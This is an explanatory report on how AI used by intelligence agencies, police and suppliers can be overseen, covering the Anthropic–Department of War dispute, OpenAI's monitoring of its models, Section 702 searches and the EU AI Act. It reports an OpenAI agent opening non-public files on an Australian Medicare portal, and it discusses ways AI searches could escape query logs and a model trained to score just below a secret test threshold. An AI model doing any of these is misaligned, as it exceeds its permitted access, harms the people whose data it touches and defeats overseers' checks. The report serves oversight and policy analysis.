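As of autumn 2026, Lin's permanent injunction blocks one designation, while the other remains in force. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that unless Anthropic succeeds, federal contractors that rely on Claude face legal risk and disruption. According to Mondaq, contractors need to remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

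### How the NSA gained and lost Mythos

While these cases were under way, The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos* relayed a report that the NSA was using Mythos, which Anthropic had limited to about 40 organisations because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release. The NSA is part of the department that was trying to exclude Anthropic. Lin's order mentions similar news reports from April and describes "productive and constructive" talks between Amodei and the White House about Mythos that month.

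Parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, attributes this to the White House. The Bulwark's *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where's Congress?*, an opinion piece, claims that the administration forced Anthropic to pull the model back while NSA analysts were using it to find weaknesses in classified American networks. Fox News' *OpenAI just revealed its NATIONAL SECURITY playbook* later referred to "past export controls" on Mythos, which suggests the controls have ended but doesn't establish that the NSA has regained access.

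These press reports also leave open where Mythos was running. If Anthropic was able to withdraw it, at least some analysts probably reached it through servers that Anthropic or a partner controlled, unlike the Claude Gov models that Anthropic couldn't shut down. Michael had feared that a supplier would take a model away from its users, but here the pressure to do so came from the White House.

### A supplier that keeps watching

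OpenAI says it can "independently verify" that the Department of War respects the company's limits on how its model is used in classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) attributes this to three arrangements. OpenAI runs the model itself and provides it only through the cloud. It also controls the safety software and can update its classifiers, which are models that screen requests for forbidden uses. Finally, some of its engineers and safety researchers have security clearances and work with the department. OpenAI can end the contract if the department violates the limits.

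OpenAI's limits are close to Anthropic's, with an added ban on high-stakes automated decisions. The contract permits "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stood at signing, so later changes to those laws wouldn't loosen the limits. A few days after the announcement, the parties added a ban on intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The NSA and other intelligence agencies in the department would need a new agreement to use the system.

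This should catch more than a usage policy alone, because OpenAI can examine requests. But a classifier, like a model trained to refuse, can't determine from two lists of phone locations why somebody wants to match them. If it raises an alert, OpenAI still has to ask the department whether the surveillance was intentional. In its principles for national security work, OpenAI also accepts that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings.

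Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He later apologised for the memo's tone and said it didn't reflect his considered views. The public can't easily judge who was right, because the evidence would be in classified logs.

OpenAI, by its own description, has more power to interfere with the department's use of its models than Anthropic had with Claude Gov. A supplier that can inspect requests and change the filters can also block a legitimate request during an operation. The department accepted this risk from OpenAI in the same week it cited a similar risk as grounds for excluding Anthropic.

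### Should a supplier equip its customers' overseers?

OpenAI says that overseeing the government is not its job. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), published in August, offers help to the public bodies whose job it is. Over the following year, it plans to provide:

- $5 million in training, technical support and credits for OpenAI's own products
- trial versions of tools that help authorised reviewers examine the records behind a decision, including the model's inputs, its outputs and any other software it used
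- help in identifying where AI could make oversight more effective.

The reviewing bodies would keep control of the evidence and findings, and only authorised officials could see them. The tools would work with other companies' models "where feasible". OpenAI also promises to consult civil society groups and technical experts.

Reviewers using methods designed for paper records can't read millions of prompts, so the help would be useful. But the amount is small compared with Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the department, which alone was worth up to $200 million. Part of it is also credits for OpenAI's products, and once those run out, a reviewing body may have to pay the company whose models it examines.

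The obvious objection is that OpenAI has a conflict of interest, because it earns money from the agencies under review and a serious finding could lose it a customer or show that its model was at fault. Keeping the findings from OpenAI prevents the company from editing them, but a tool also influences a review earlier, when it selects which records to show first.

A subtler problem is that a reviewer who uses the same model as the agency may repeat its errors. Suppose an agency's model screens surveillance requests and wrongly approves 10 improper ones. A reviewer who runs the same model on the same records may well approve the same 10. A different model that catches 90% of improper requests, and whose errors are unrelated to the first model's, would on average catch nine of them.

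A reviewing body could accept the training and still protect itself by insisting on running OpenAI's tools with a rival's model, checking a sample of records by hand and keeping its data in a format it can take elsewhere. If the tools allow this, the conflict of interest seems manageable. But they can't supply records that an agency never kept or refuses to hand over.

### Who should report what an agent did?

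Sometimes the supplier has information that the affected organisation needs. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The agent was OpenAI's own and not a security product, but the case raises the question of who must tell an affected organisation, and how soon.

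The portal's operator might find the visit in its own logs, but the visit could look like any other. OpenAI was much better placed to know that an AI agent had opened the files, what instructions the agent had and where any copies went. Whoever has the agent's records should therefore have a duty to report, even if they have no contract with the affected organisation.

OpenAI discovered the incident at least 32 days after it happened, then took another 10 to 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out. A deadline that starts at discovery would shorten only the second delay, and it would favour companies that rarely check what their agents have done. Developers would therefore also need to be required to review their agents' logs regularly.

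After a discovery, a company may need time to confirm that the files weren't public, since a false alarm wastes the other organisation's time. But it can send a private warning with the address, the time and the file names before it understands why the agent opened the files. A few days should usually be enough to send this warning, and a full explanation can follow.

At least 72 days passed between the incident and OpenAI's notice. An operator that deletes its logs after 60 days would have had no logs of the incident left to compare with OpenAI's account. Anyone else who had found the same way in could also have used it in the meantime. The decision whether to inform patients also falls to the operator, because it knows what the files contain.

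If a customer had been running the agent in its own cloud with no data returned, OpenAI would have had no logs in which to discover the incident, and the customer would have had to report itself. If the agent had been running for an intelligence agency, the agency might have had the only complete record and a legal reason to keep it secret. Medicare might then have learned what happened only if an overseer with the power to inform it had read the logs.

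## Can watchdogs inspect the AI that secret agencies use?

The public can't read an intelligence agency's records of what its models did, and the people a model flagged don't know those records exist. A few overseers are allowed to read them on the public's behalf, but they have to judge a system that the agency's own staff can't fully explain.

The legal scholar Ashley Deeks named this problem in her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*. One box is the secrecy around national security decisions, which keeps outsiders from learning what the government did. The other is the model, because even the officials who act on its output can't see how it was produced. She summarizes the argument in a Just Security essay of the same name. One example there is the software the US Defense Department uses to find threatening activity, and ultimately potential targets, in thousands of hours of drone footage.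 If the software picked out the wrong truck and the file were declassified, the public would learn that a model had chosen the truck, but not why.

Deeks worries that secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink, and that few people are in a position to notice. She doesn't assume that officials act in bad faith.

### How AI changes each watchdog's work

Since the public can't check secret decisions, Deeks looks to people who can. Lawyers inside the agencies are often the first to check, because they advise before an operation. In *Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's excerpt from her book, she asks readers to imagine that the lawyers assessing the raid on Osama bin Laden had also had to assess AI tools that found him. They would have needed to know whether any of the training data came from surveillance that lacked a required warrant, which is hard to trace if a contractor trained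 the model. They might also have had to decide whether a law that assumes human judgement allows machine judgement.

Lawyers and officials have struggled to understand technology simpler than AI. Deeks recalls that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence once misunderstood how some surveillance tools worked, and so misinformed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews spying requests in secret.

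Congressional committees have few technical staff and often struggle to get access to secret programmes. Legislators also may not be told that an intelligence report relied on an AI model, in which case they have no reason to ask about the model's errors.

Judges rarely hear national security cases and usually defer to the government when they do. Deeks warns of "double unaccountability". After a drone strike, outsiders may not know whether the CIA or the Defense Department carried it out. If a model helped choose the target, even someone who knows the agency may be unable to tell whether the analyst, the engineer or the contractor is responsible for an error.

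An inspector general, an agency's internal investigator, can interview everyone involved. But if they all say the model ranked the target first, the interviews won't explain why it did.

Deeks suggests that AI makes leaks a weaker check. One plausible reason is that a model can do work that once took dozens of analysts, so fewer people know enough to object. Potential whistleblowers may also find wrongdoing harder to recognise, since someone who would notice an order to spy on a journalist may see nothing unusual in a list of names ranked by a model.

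### What Deeks proposes, and what Patel doubts

Deeks wants Congress to pass a law on high-risk AI in national security, modelled on the one that makes the government report covert operations to Congress. Congress could also set up a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff. She would also enlist foreign allies, state governments and technology companies, which can bargain with the government because they have information or infrastructure it needs.

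Faiza Patel co-directs the national security programme at the Brennan Center, an American legal institute that campaigns for limits on surveillance. In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), her review of the book, she agrees with its account of the problem but questions several of its remedies.

She points out that the covert action law is written for separate events that somebody can report, while a model that sorts battlefield data may run all day. Congress would have to decide which of the model's outputs, if any, it wants reported. A workable trigger for reporting might be the decision to use a model for a new purpose, because that decision happens on a particular day and somebody has to approve it.

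Patel also doubts that companies eager to sell AI to the military will restrain the military. The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War has since given both writers some support. Anthropic held to its limits, as Deeks might have hoped, but the department turned to OpenAI instead.

Deeks calls for "radical transparency" about how the government plans to use AI. Patel expects this could produce boilerplate, and would rather see specific documents released. Congress already requires the government to consider declassifying important opinions of the surveillance court, and the published ones have let the public judge whether some programmes were legal. Patel proposes doing the same for the court's opinions on AI, and for the inventories of high-impact systems that a 2024 presidential memorandum required. The government has since rescinded the Biden administration's framework for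 AI in national security, which supports her view that such duties should be set by law.

### Access, skill, timing and power

A watchdog needs legal access to the system and the skill to understand it. It also has to look early enough to prevent harm, and it needs the power to make the agency change something. The main watchdogs in the United States, Canada and Britain compare roughly as follows:

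| Watchdog | Legal access | Technical skill | Timing | Power to compel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US congressional committees | Classified briefings, sometimes after a struggle | Few specialists | Mostly after the agency reports something | Can change the law or withhold money |
| US surveillance court | Mainly what the government submits | Judges, not engineers | Before a programme starts, then yearly | Can refuse approval or order corrections |
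| US inspectors general | Their own agency's files and staff | Varies by agency | Mostly afterwards | Can recommend |
| US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Classified information | Would need far more resources to cover AI, according to Patel | Mostly afterwards | Can recommend |
| Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) | Everything except Cabinet confidences | May inspect systems itself | Mostly afterwards | Can recommend |
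| Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Agencies must provide information | Has a panel of technical advisers | Before, for warrants, and afterwards | Can refuse a warrant |

None of these watchdogs is strong in all four columns. The American court can stop a programme, but it depends largely on the government's description of it. NSIRA can inspect agencies directly but can't order them to switch a model off.

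Skill is probably the easiest of the four to improve, since a watchdog can hire engineers. Timing is harder, because an agency that updates its model every month will use about a dozen versions between the court's yearly reviews.

A watchdog's legal access also tends to cover only what the agency holds. Even a watchdog with a right to every file won't find the supplier's training data if the agency never received it.

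Even an expert with full access can't measure some kinds of error. An inspector can check a model that searches satellite images for missile sites by looking at the sites. But Patel (2026) points out in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that predictions about people can't be checked this way. If a model flags a man as a threat and he never attacks anybody, the model may have been wrong, or something may have stopped him. An inspector would have to ask what evidence the agency had besides the prediction.

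Watchdogs can also keep their legal powers but lose the ability to use them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, claims that the Trump administration has destroyed the oversight board's capacity to operate, politicised the Justice Department's inspector general and abolished the FBI's Office of Internal Auditing. The first claim seems too strong, because the board still published a report on foreign surveillance in 2026.

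### What NSIRA can open, and what Privacy International has to guess

In October 2025, NSIRA told thirteen Canadian ministers that it was starting a review of AI in national security and intelligence. The notice, *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says the review will examine how departments define, use and govern the technology. NSIRA may demand documents, interviews and access to systems, and may inspect some of those systems independently.

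Copies went to the heads of the intelligence services, but also to the tax authority and the Food Inspection Agency. That breadth makes sense because a reviewer has to find out where the models are before inspecting any of them. NSIRA describes the result as a baseline for later reviews, so its first findings may concern policies and inventories more than error rates. Inspections would matter most for Deeks's problem. For example, inspectors could find in a system's records that staff approve each result in four seconds, even though the department's written policy requires a person to check every one.

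NSIRA can't see Cabinet confidences, the records of ministers' private deliberations. So it could examine a risky model and the staff who use it, but perhaps not the discussion in which ministers decided to accept the risk.

In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner oversees the agencies' surveillance. Judges working with the Commissioner must approve the most intrusive warrants before they take effect, and inspectors examine the agencies' conduct afterwards. The warrants mainly concern what an agency may collect and examine, so judges may not review a new model for sorting data the agency already holds. Inspectors could still find the model later if they ask the right questions.

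The campaign group Privacy International has no such access, so its researchers relied on leaked documents, procurement notices and speeches for *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026. They conclude that British agencies appear to use AI to summarise text, analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and identify targets.

Privacy International acknowledges that it also relied on assumptions drawn from other countries' practices and from what AI tools can do. Some claims need little guesswork, because in 2024 the heads of MI6 and the CIA said publicly that their agencies used AI for summarising and for finding key information in large amounts of data. A tool's ability to identify targets is much weaker evidence that a British agency uses it for that purpose.

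The group's claims about the law are better supported, because anybody can read the law. It finds that British agencies can escape parts of the rules on data protection, human rights and equality, and that the main surveillance act leaves serious gaps. But outsiders can't establish its conclusion that the agencies use AI with "few guardrails or consequences", because they can't see the agencies' internal rules or most of what inspectors find. The Commissioner, by contrast, can examine a system but can't publish its secrets.

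### Rules for a person who types in a name

American foreign surveillance is a good test of whether old rules still work when a model does the searching, because the government has published many of them. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allowed agencies to collect foreigners' messages from American phone and internet companies without a court order for each person. It covered nearly 300,000 targets in 2024. When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect the American's messages too.

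The law lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) says that existing court orders remain valid until they expire, and that the court reportedly approved another year of surveillance in March. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* says that approval runs until 17 March 2027. The House of Representatives voted to renew the law in April, but in June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the renewal.

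In November, the attorney general and the heads of American intelligence asked Congress to restore the law. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), its inclusion in the annual defence bill was still unsettled on 18 November. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) reports that the administration wants a vote before Democrats take control of Congress in January, because Democrats would probably demand stronger warrant rules for searching Americans' data. If Congress does nothing, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target once the current orders expire.

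Supporters have evidence that the programme is useful. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, cites the oversight board's finding that almost two-thirds of the president's daily intelligence briefs in 2025 contained Section 702 material. The board also learned that agencies had thwarted threats to lives and infrastructure by searching for Americans' information.

Three kinds of rules protect Americans whose messages end up in the database:

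- Targeting. Analysts may aim the surveillance only at foreigners who they reasonably believe are abroad.
- Minimisation. Agencies delete irrelevant information about Americans, limit how long they keep the rest, and usually replace an American's name in reports with a label such as "USP1".
- Querying. Before an analyst searches the raw data, she needs a foreign-intelligence purpose, search terms that are not too broad, and a written reason based on facts.

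The FBI has additional rules. Its staff need a supervisor's or lawyer's approval before searching for an American, as The American Prospect (2026) reports.

Much of the legal argument for the programme also depends on these rules. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the Texas Law Review, explains that the surveillance court considers warrantless searches for Americans reasonable largely because the three sets of rules limit the intrusion. A model that weakened the rules would therefore weaken the case for searching without a warrant.

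Patel argues that language models would do this in several ways. The agencies may generally keep unreviewed messages for five years, but can keep messages longer if an analyst marks them as potentially useful. An analyst who expects a model to find connections that people miss has a reason to mark almost everything. Patel also thinks a model could work out who "USP1" is from the details in several reports. Normally an analyst has to request the name, and the agency records both the request and its decision. A model's guess might leave no such record, and the analyst could act on the guess even if it was wrong.

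### Searching by meaning

The querying rules are mostly written for analysts who look for an American by entering a name, phone number or email address. With a language model, an analyst can search by meaning instead. The model turns each message and the analyst's question into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software then returns the messages whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

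If the software scales every list so that its squares add up to 1, it can measure closeness by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ

Identical lists score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose an analyst asks "Who is organising a protest?" and the model turns the question into (0.6, 0.8):

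| Message | Contains "protest" | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I protest! This phone bill is wrong." | Yes | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.35 |
| "Bring the banners to the square at noon." | No | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 |

A search for the word "protest" finds only the complaint about the phone bill, while a search by meaning that returns every message scoring above 0.7 finds only the one about the banners. If an American wrote that message, the analyst has found her without typing her name, which is what worries Patel.

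According to the Texas note, the surveillance court allowed the NSA in 2023 to treat automated sorting and labelling of data as "processing", which doesn't count as a query. In 2024 the court approved a CIA system that analyses messages as they arrive but returns results only when an analyst searches. The querying rules still apply if a machine presents messages to a person or acts on them. The court gave the example of software that puts an American on a no-fly list without human involvement.

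The note concludes that analysts have to start every search. An AI agent couldn't lawfully search on its own, because somebody has to write down a factual reason before any person or AI system looks at the data. This requirement addresses the fear that models will search the database unsupervised.

It doesn't fully answer Patel, though. The question about the protest would count as a query, so the analyst would have to record it, and an auditor would probably reject its purpose. But suppose she asks, "Who has been helping this target raise money?" That purpose is proper and easy to write down. Because the question names no American, the additional rules for searches about Americans would probably not apply, even if the first five people named in the answer were Americans.

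Whether and how often this happens is secret. The published opinions are heavily redacted, and the Texas note only infers that the approved tools resemble a search engine with a language model. Patel likewise describes what models could do, not actual misuse by an agency.

### What the query log leaves out

Auditors check compliance partly by reading the log of queries. How much they learn depends on how the analyst reached the American:

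| What the analyst does | What the log is likely to contain | What the auditor would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Types an American's email address | The address, the date, her name and her reason | Little, if the reason is honest |
| Asks a model who is helping a target | The question and her reason | Which Americans the model brought up, unless the log includes results |
| Gives an agent a task, and it writes 40 searches | Perhaps only the task | Any of the 40 search terms the system didn't save |
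| Asks a model who "USP1" is in finished reports | Perhaps nothing, because she hasn't searched the raw data | That she learned or guessed the name |

The Cato Institute describes a related danger, in which AI combines many harmless-looking queries into a file on one person. If three agencies each made some of the queries, each agency's auditor could approve its share without seeing the file.

The FBI has already failed to log searches made with much simpler software. In August 2024, Justice Department overseers learned that the FBI had a tool for filtering Section 702 data, according to the Brennan Center. Staff could use it to pick out the messages of particular Americans, but nobody counted or tracked these searches. Elizabeth Goitein, Patel's colleague at the Brennan Center, told The American Prospect that the tool worked on lists of people in contact with a target, whose information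 the FBI had already pulled from the larger database. Goitein (2026) testified to Congress that the number of such searches and the share that broke the rules remain unknown.

The problem may have extended beyond the FBI. An opinion piece in Homeland Security News Wire, *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, says an unpublished court ruling this year criticised similar filters at the NSA and CIA too. The Western Journal's *DOJ Reportedly Appealing Ruling* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the government is appealing the ruling.

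The available compliance figures are high, but an audit of the search log misses any searches that weren't logged. The oversight board found that the FBI followed the query rules 98.5% of the time, and the FBI's director has claimed more than 99% and a "continuous double audit". Suppose auditors check 10,000 logged searches and find that 9,850 followed the rules. If staff also ran 5,000 unlogged searches, the auditors would still report 98.5% compliance, but the true rate could be anywhere from 66% (if none of the unlogged searches followed the rules) to 99% (if all of them did).

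So an auditor should first ask for a list of every tool that can access the data, and compare that list with the tools that write to the log. The auditor doesn't need to understand how a model works to do this. The comparison would have exposed the FBI's filter, and would also expose a language model connected to the same database.

Congress could also specify what the log must contain. According to a summary from Senator Lee's office, one bill would require each search term, the date, a factual reason and the name of the officer responsible. For an automated query, the officer responsible would be whoever caused it. If an AI agent ran 40 searches, the log would then show 40 entries under the name of the analyst who set the task. The rule would help less with searches by meaning, because the list of terms would still contain no American's name. To cover those searches, the log would also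 have to include the results.

Restore the Fourth, a privacy campaign group, fears in *Why bother querying FISA databases when you can prompt instead* that agencies will avoid the log by describing questions to a model as prompts instead of queries. The court's reasoning so far leaves them little room to do this, because it depends on whether a person gets to see the messages. But the FBI was already using its filter before the court ruled on it, and the same could happen with a model.

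### A secret test for new models

Intelligence agencies now also inspect other organizations' AI. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It requires federal agencies to build a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests) for the hacking abilities of AI models, and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting other officials.

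The order also sets up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can ask whether a model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to IBM's *White House order creates classified benchmark for advanced AI models*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists 1 August 2026 as the deadline for both the benchmark and the arrangement.

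The government has a good reason to keep the tests secret. Hickok (2026) acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that an adversary who could read them might work out which attacks the American government can and can't detect. A developer who knew the tests could also train a model to score just below the threshold. The government also has knowledge to contribute. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, welcomed the order partly because officials know about threats that companies can't see.

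Merve Hickok, who runs a research group on AI policy, objects that almost nobody outside the NSA and the participating companies will know where the threshold is or whether the agency applies it consistently. The order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives Congress's auditors no role. She contrasts this with the approval of medicines and cars, where the government publishes its criteria and courts can review its decisions. Even security staff at companies that run power grids or hospitals may not learn what a model can do to their systems.

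The order is slightly more open than she suggests, because it allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". But officials decide what is appropriate, and a developer that disagrees with an assessment has no obvious way to challenge it. The NSA also has an interest in the matter, since it reportedly uses one of the most capable hacking models.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to accept such judgements on trust alone. Secrecy is justified mainly for the test questions and for detailed results that would help an attacker. There is little reason to hide how many models the NSA has tested, how often it changes the threshold, or whether a second team reached the same result. The government could publish that information and let a cleared inspector from outside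 the NSA rerun the tests on a few models.

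## What does the law require, and which security uses does it exempt?

Suppliers and agencies can usually keep their records closed unless a law requires disclosure. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is probably the most detailed law of this kind. It imposes duties on suppliers ("providers") and on the organisations that use their systems ("deployers"). The duties that matter most here apply only to "high-risk" systems, and none takes effect before December 2027.

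A system can count as high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as face recognition, border control and exam marking. Annex I covers products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. An AI system that is one of these products, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product needs an assessment by an outside body.

### Four duties that depend on each other

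Suppose a European police force has a still of a burglar from a shop's camera and searches a database of faces for him. Four articles of the Act determine what anybody can find out about the search afterwards:

| Article | Duty | What becomes visible, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| 12, logging | The supplier builds software that records events automatically | When the search ran, which database it used, which image produced a match and who checked it: to the force, and to a regulator that asks |
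| 13, information | The supplier writes instructions for use | Accuracy, known weaknesses and, "when appropriate", performance for particular groups: to the force |
| 14, human oversight | The supplier designs the software so that a person can interpret, override and stop it | The result and its limits: to the officer on duty |
| 26, deployers' duties | The force follows the instructions, assigns trained staff, watches for faults and keeps the logs for at least six months | Faults: to the supplier and the regulator. The use of AI: in principle, to the person affected |

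An officer needs the error rates that Article 13 requires to judge when to override a match, and the force can keep logs only if the software generates them. Article 13 would also have helped South Wales Police, which learned about NEC's training data only after Bridges sued. But it requires information about training data only "when appropriate", so a supplier could still argue that protecting its trade secrets takes priority.

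The logs may contain less than an investigator needs. Article 12 sets minimum contents for face recognition logs, and these don't include the score, the threshold or the model's version. The minimum retention period of six months is also short. Michigan's state police reported their match for Robert Williams in March 2019, and Detroit's police arrested him ten months later, when a log kept for only the minimum period would already have been deleted.

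Article 26 partly makes up for this. Police must document each search of stored footage in the case file, and they may not make a decision with adverse legal effects based only on the result. They also need approval from a judge or a similar authority within 48 hours at the latest, but not for the initial identification of a suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. That exception probably covers the search that led to Williams.

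Under the EU AI Act, organisations normally have to tell people when a high-risk system helped to make a decision about them. The police follow a separate EU directive that lets member states delay or omit this notice, so a person whose face was matched may find out late or not at all. The Act's right to an explanation has similar exceptions.

### The two-person check

Article 14 adds a rule for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical traits. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The European Commission's *Article 14* page includes an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the check is disproportionate under EU or national law. The check therefore applies to the police by default, but a parliament can exempt the organisations most likely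 to use the technology.

The check is also fairly light. According to the recital (an explanatory paragraph in the law's preamble) on artificialintelligenceact.eu, one of the two people can be the system's operator, and automatically logging each check can be enough. The stated aim is to avoid unnecessary burdens and delays.

A second checker adds little if she repeats the first one's mistakes. Suppose each officer wrongly confirms 30% of the software's false matches. If their errors were unrelated, two officers would both confirm only 9%. But some lookalikes are more convincing than others. If each officer confirms 10% of the less convincing half and 50% of the more convincing half, the average is still 30%, but two officers working separately would both confirm 1% of the first half and 25% of the second, or 13% overall. If the second officer sees the first one's answer and always agrees,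 the figure stays at 30%.

### What changed in 2026

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The stated reason was that technical standards and national regulators were not ready. That is a fair reason, since a supplier can't be sure its logging is good enough without a standard.

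If a system was on the market before the new date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A system counts as on the market from the date the first unit of its type and model went on sale. A police force could therefore buy an unchanged 2026 product in 2029 and use it until August 2030 without the logs that a newer product would need. The rule on design changes also gives suppliers a reason to describe their updates as minor.

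Other changes in the Omnibus should make systems easier to check. If a company turns another supplier's software into a high-risk system, for example by building a police tool on a general image model, the original supplier has to provide technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the software fails, and give access for testing. This extends what Cobbe and colleagues call the accountability horizon. Regulators can fine a supplier that doesn't cooperate, but a supplier can avoid the duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

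Under the Omnibus, organisations using high-risk systems may also process data on ethnicity and other sensitive traits to look for bias, if other data won't do. A force in the position of South Wales Police could use this permission to find out who had walked past its cameras. But it isn't required to, and it isn't allowed to pass the data to other parties, which could make it awkward to hire an outside laboratory.

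### Where the duties stop

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an intelligence agency or a private contractor. The exclusion depends on the purpose, so if an agency lends its model to the police for ordinary crime, the Act covers the police's use. A supplier that sells one model for both excluded and non-excluded purposes must also meet the Act's duties, although the agency's use for national security remains exempt. The word "exclusively" keeps the exclusion fairly narrow on paper, but outsiders can't easily check whether a secret model is used only for excluded purposes.

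The Act still covers police and border systems, but the public can't see their entries in its database. Article 49 requires suppliers and public authorities to register most Annex III systems in this EU database. Entries for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. Even that section omits the description of a system's inputs and logic and the summary of the user's assessment of risks to people's rights, so a regulator who wants those has to request them.

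Cybersecurity tools are excluded earlier, by the definition of a safety component. Annex III includes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply, but under a recital to the original Act, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify. A plausible reason is that defenders need to update their tools quickly, and a formal assessment could delay those updates.

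The Omnibus makes this exception slightly less certain. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a law firm's summary, explains that the new rules narrow the term "safety component", so software that only assists users or improves performance doesn't automatically qualify. But under the new text a system does qualify if its failure would endanger health and safety, and people could fall ill if a water company's malware detector missed an attack on the pumps. A court might still follow the recital, which the Omnibus left in place, though a recital can only help interpret the articles, not overrule them.

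### One of four systems

Four systems show how unevenly the duties apply:

| System | Status under the Act | Required logs, information and human oversight | Who outside can look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's malware detector | Probably not high-risk: it is solely for cybersecurity, and hospitals aren't on the infrastructure list | None | Nobody, under this Act |
| School's weapons scanner | Probably not high-risk: it looks for objects, and no listed use fits | None | Nobody, under this Act |
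| Police face recognition on stored footage | High-risk | All four duties from December 2027, or by August 2030 for older systems; national law may drop the two-person check | The regulator and, through the restricted register, the Commission |
| Intelligence agency's analysis model | Excluded, if solely for national security | None | Only whatever watchdogs the country itself has |

The entries for the detector and the scanner are uncertain partly because the Commission's guidance on classification isn't final. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk appeared around the same time as the final text. Other laws also apply, such as EU data protection rules for camera images of pupils and cybersecurity rules for hospitals.

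The law's treatment of the scanner is the hardest to defend. The scanner's purpose is to protect people's safety, so it fits the new definition of a safety function better than most software. But a school isn't critical infrastructure, and a program that reads camera images generally isn't a product that needs outside assessment. Annex III does cover software that watches students for cheating during tests, so that software is high-risk, but a scanner like the one whose false alarm led police to point guns at Taki Allen probably wouldn't be. It would become high-risk if it also identified pupils by their faces.

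Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding kidnapping victims or preventing an imminent terrorist attack. Even for those purposes, a national law must permit the use, and police need prior approval except in urgent cases.

The Act doesn't help the hospital's contractor if the detector quarantines his program. It doesn't require the hospital to keep the score or the supplier to disclose how often small firms trigger false alarms. This seems reasonable for a quarantined file, because treating every spam filter as high-risk would cost a lot and prevent little harm. But the Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, so it can't easily cover a low-risk tool that somebody uses for a serious decision, such as removing the contractor from the approved list.

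### What binds American agencies now

The United States has no comparable law on AI. Presidents have set the rules for AI in national security through memorandums, which their successors can withdraw.

President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024. Its full title, listed in the AGORA policy database entry *National Security Memorandum on AI*, includes "Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence". The framework issued with it banned certain uses, such as removing humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. It also prohibited intelligence reports based solely on AI output unless they included a warning, though such warnings tend to get lost between organisations. For "high-impact" uses, agencies had to assess risks, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and list it in a yearly inventory.

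On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the earlier memorandum "and associated guidance". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first. An American intelligence agency now has to follow:

- the Constitution and ordinary laws, including those on surveillance and privacy
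- the new memorandum's general rules, which forbid using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance"
- a new policy on governing AI in national security systems, due within 90 days (by 3 September 2026), which has to include reporting requirements
- a classified annex, due by the same date
- its own rules, which it has to bring into line and review every year.

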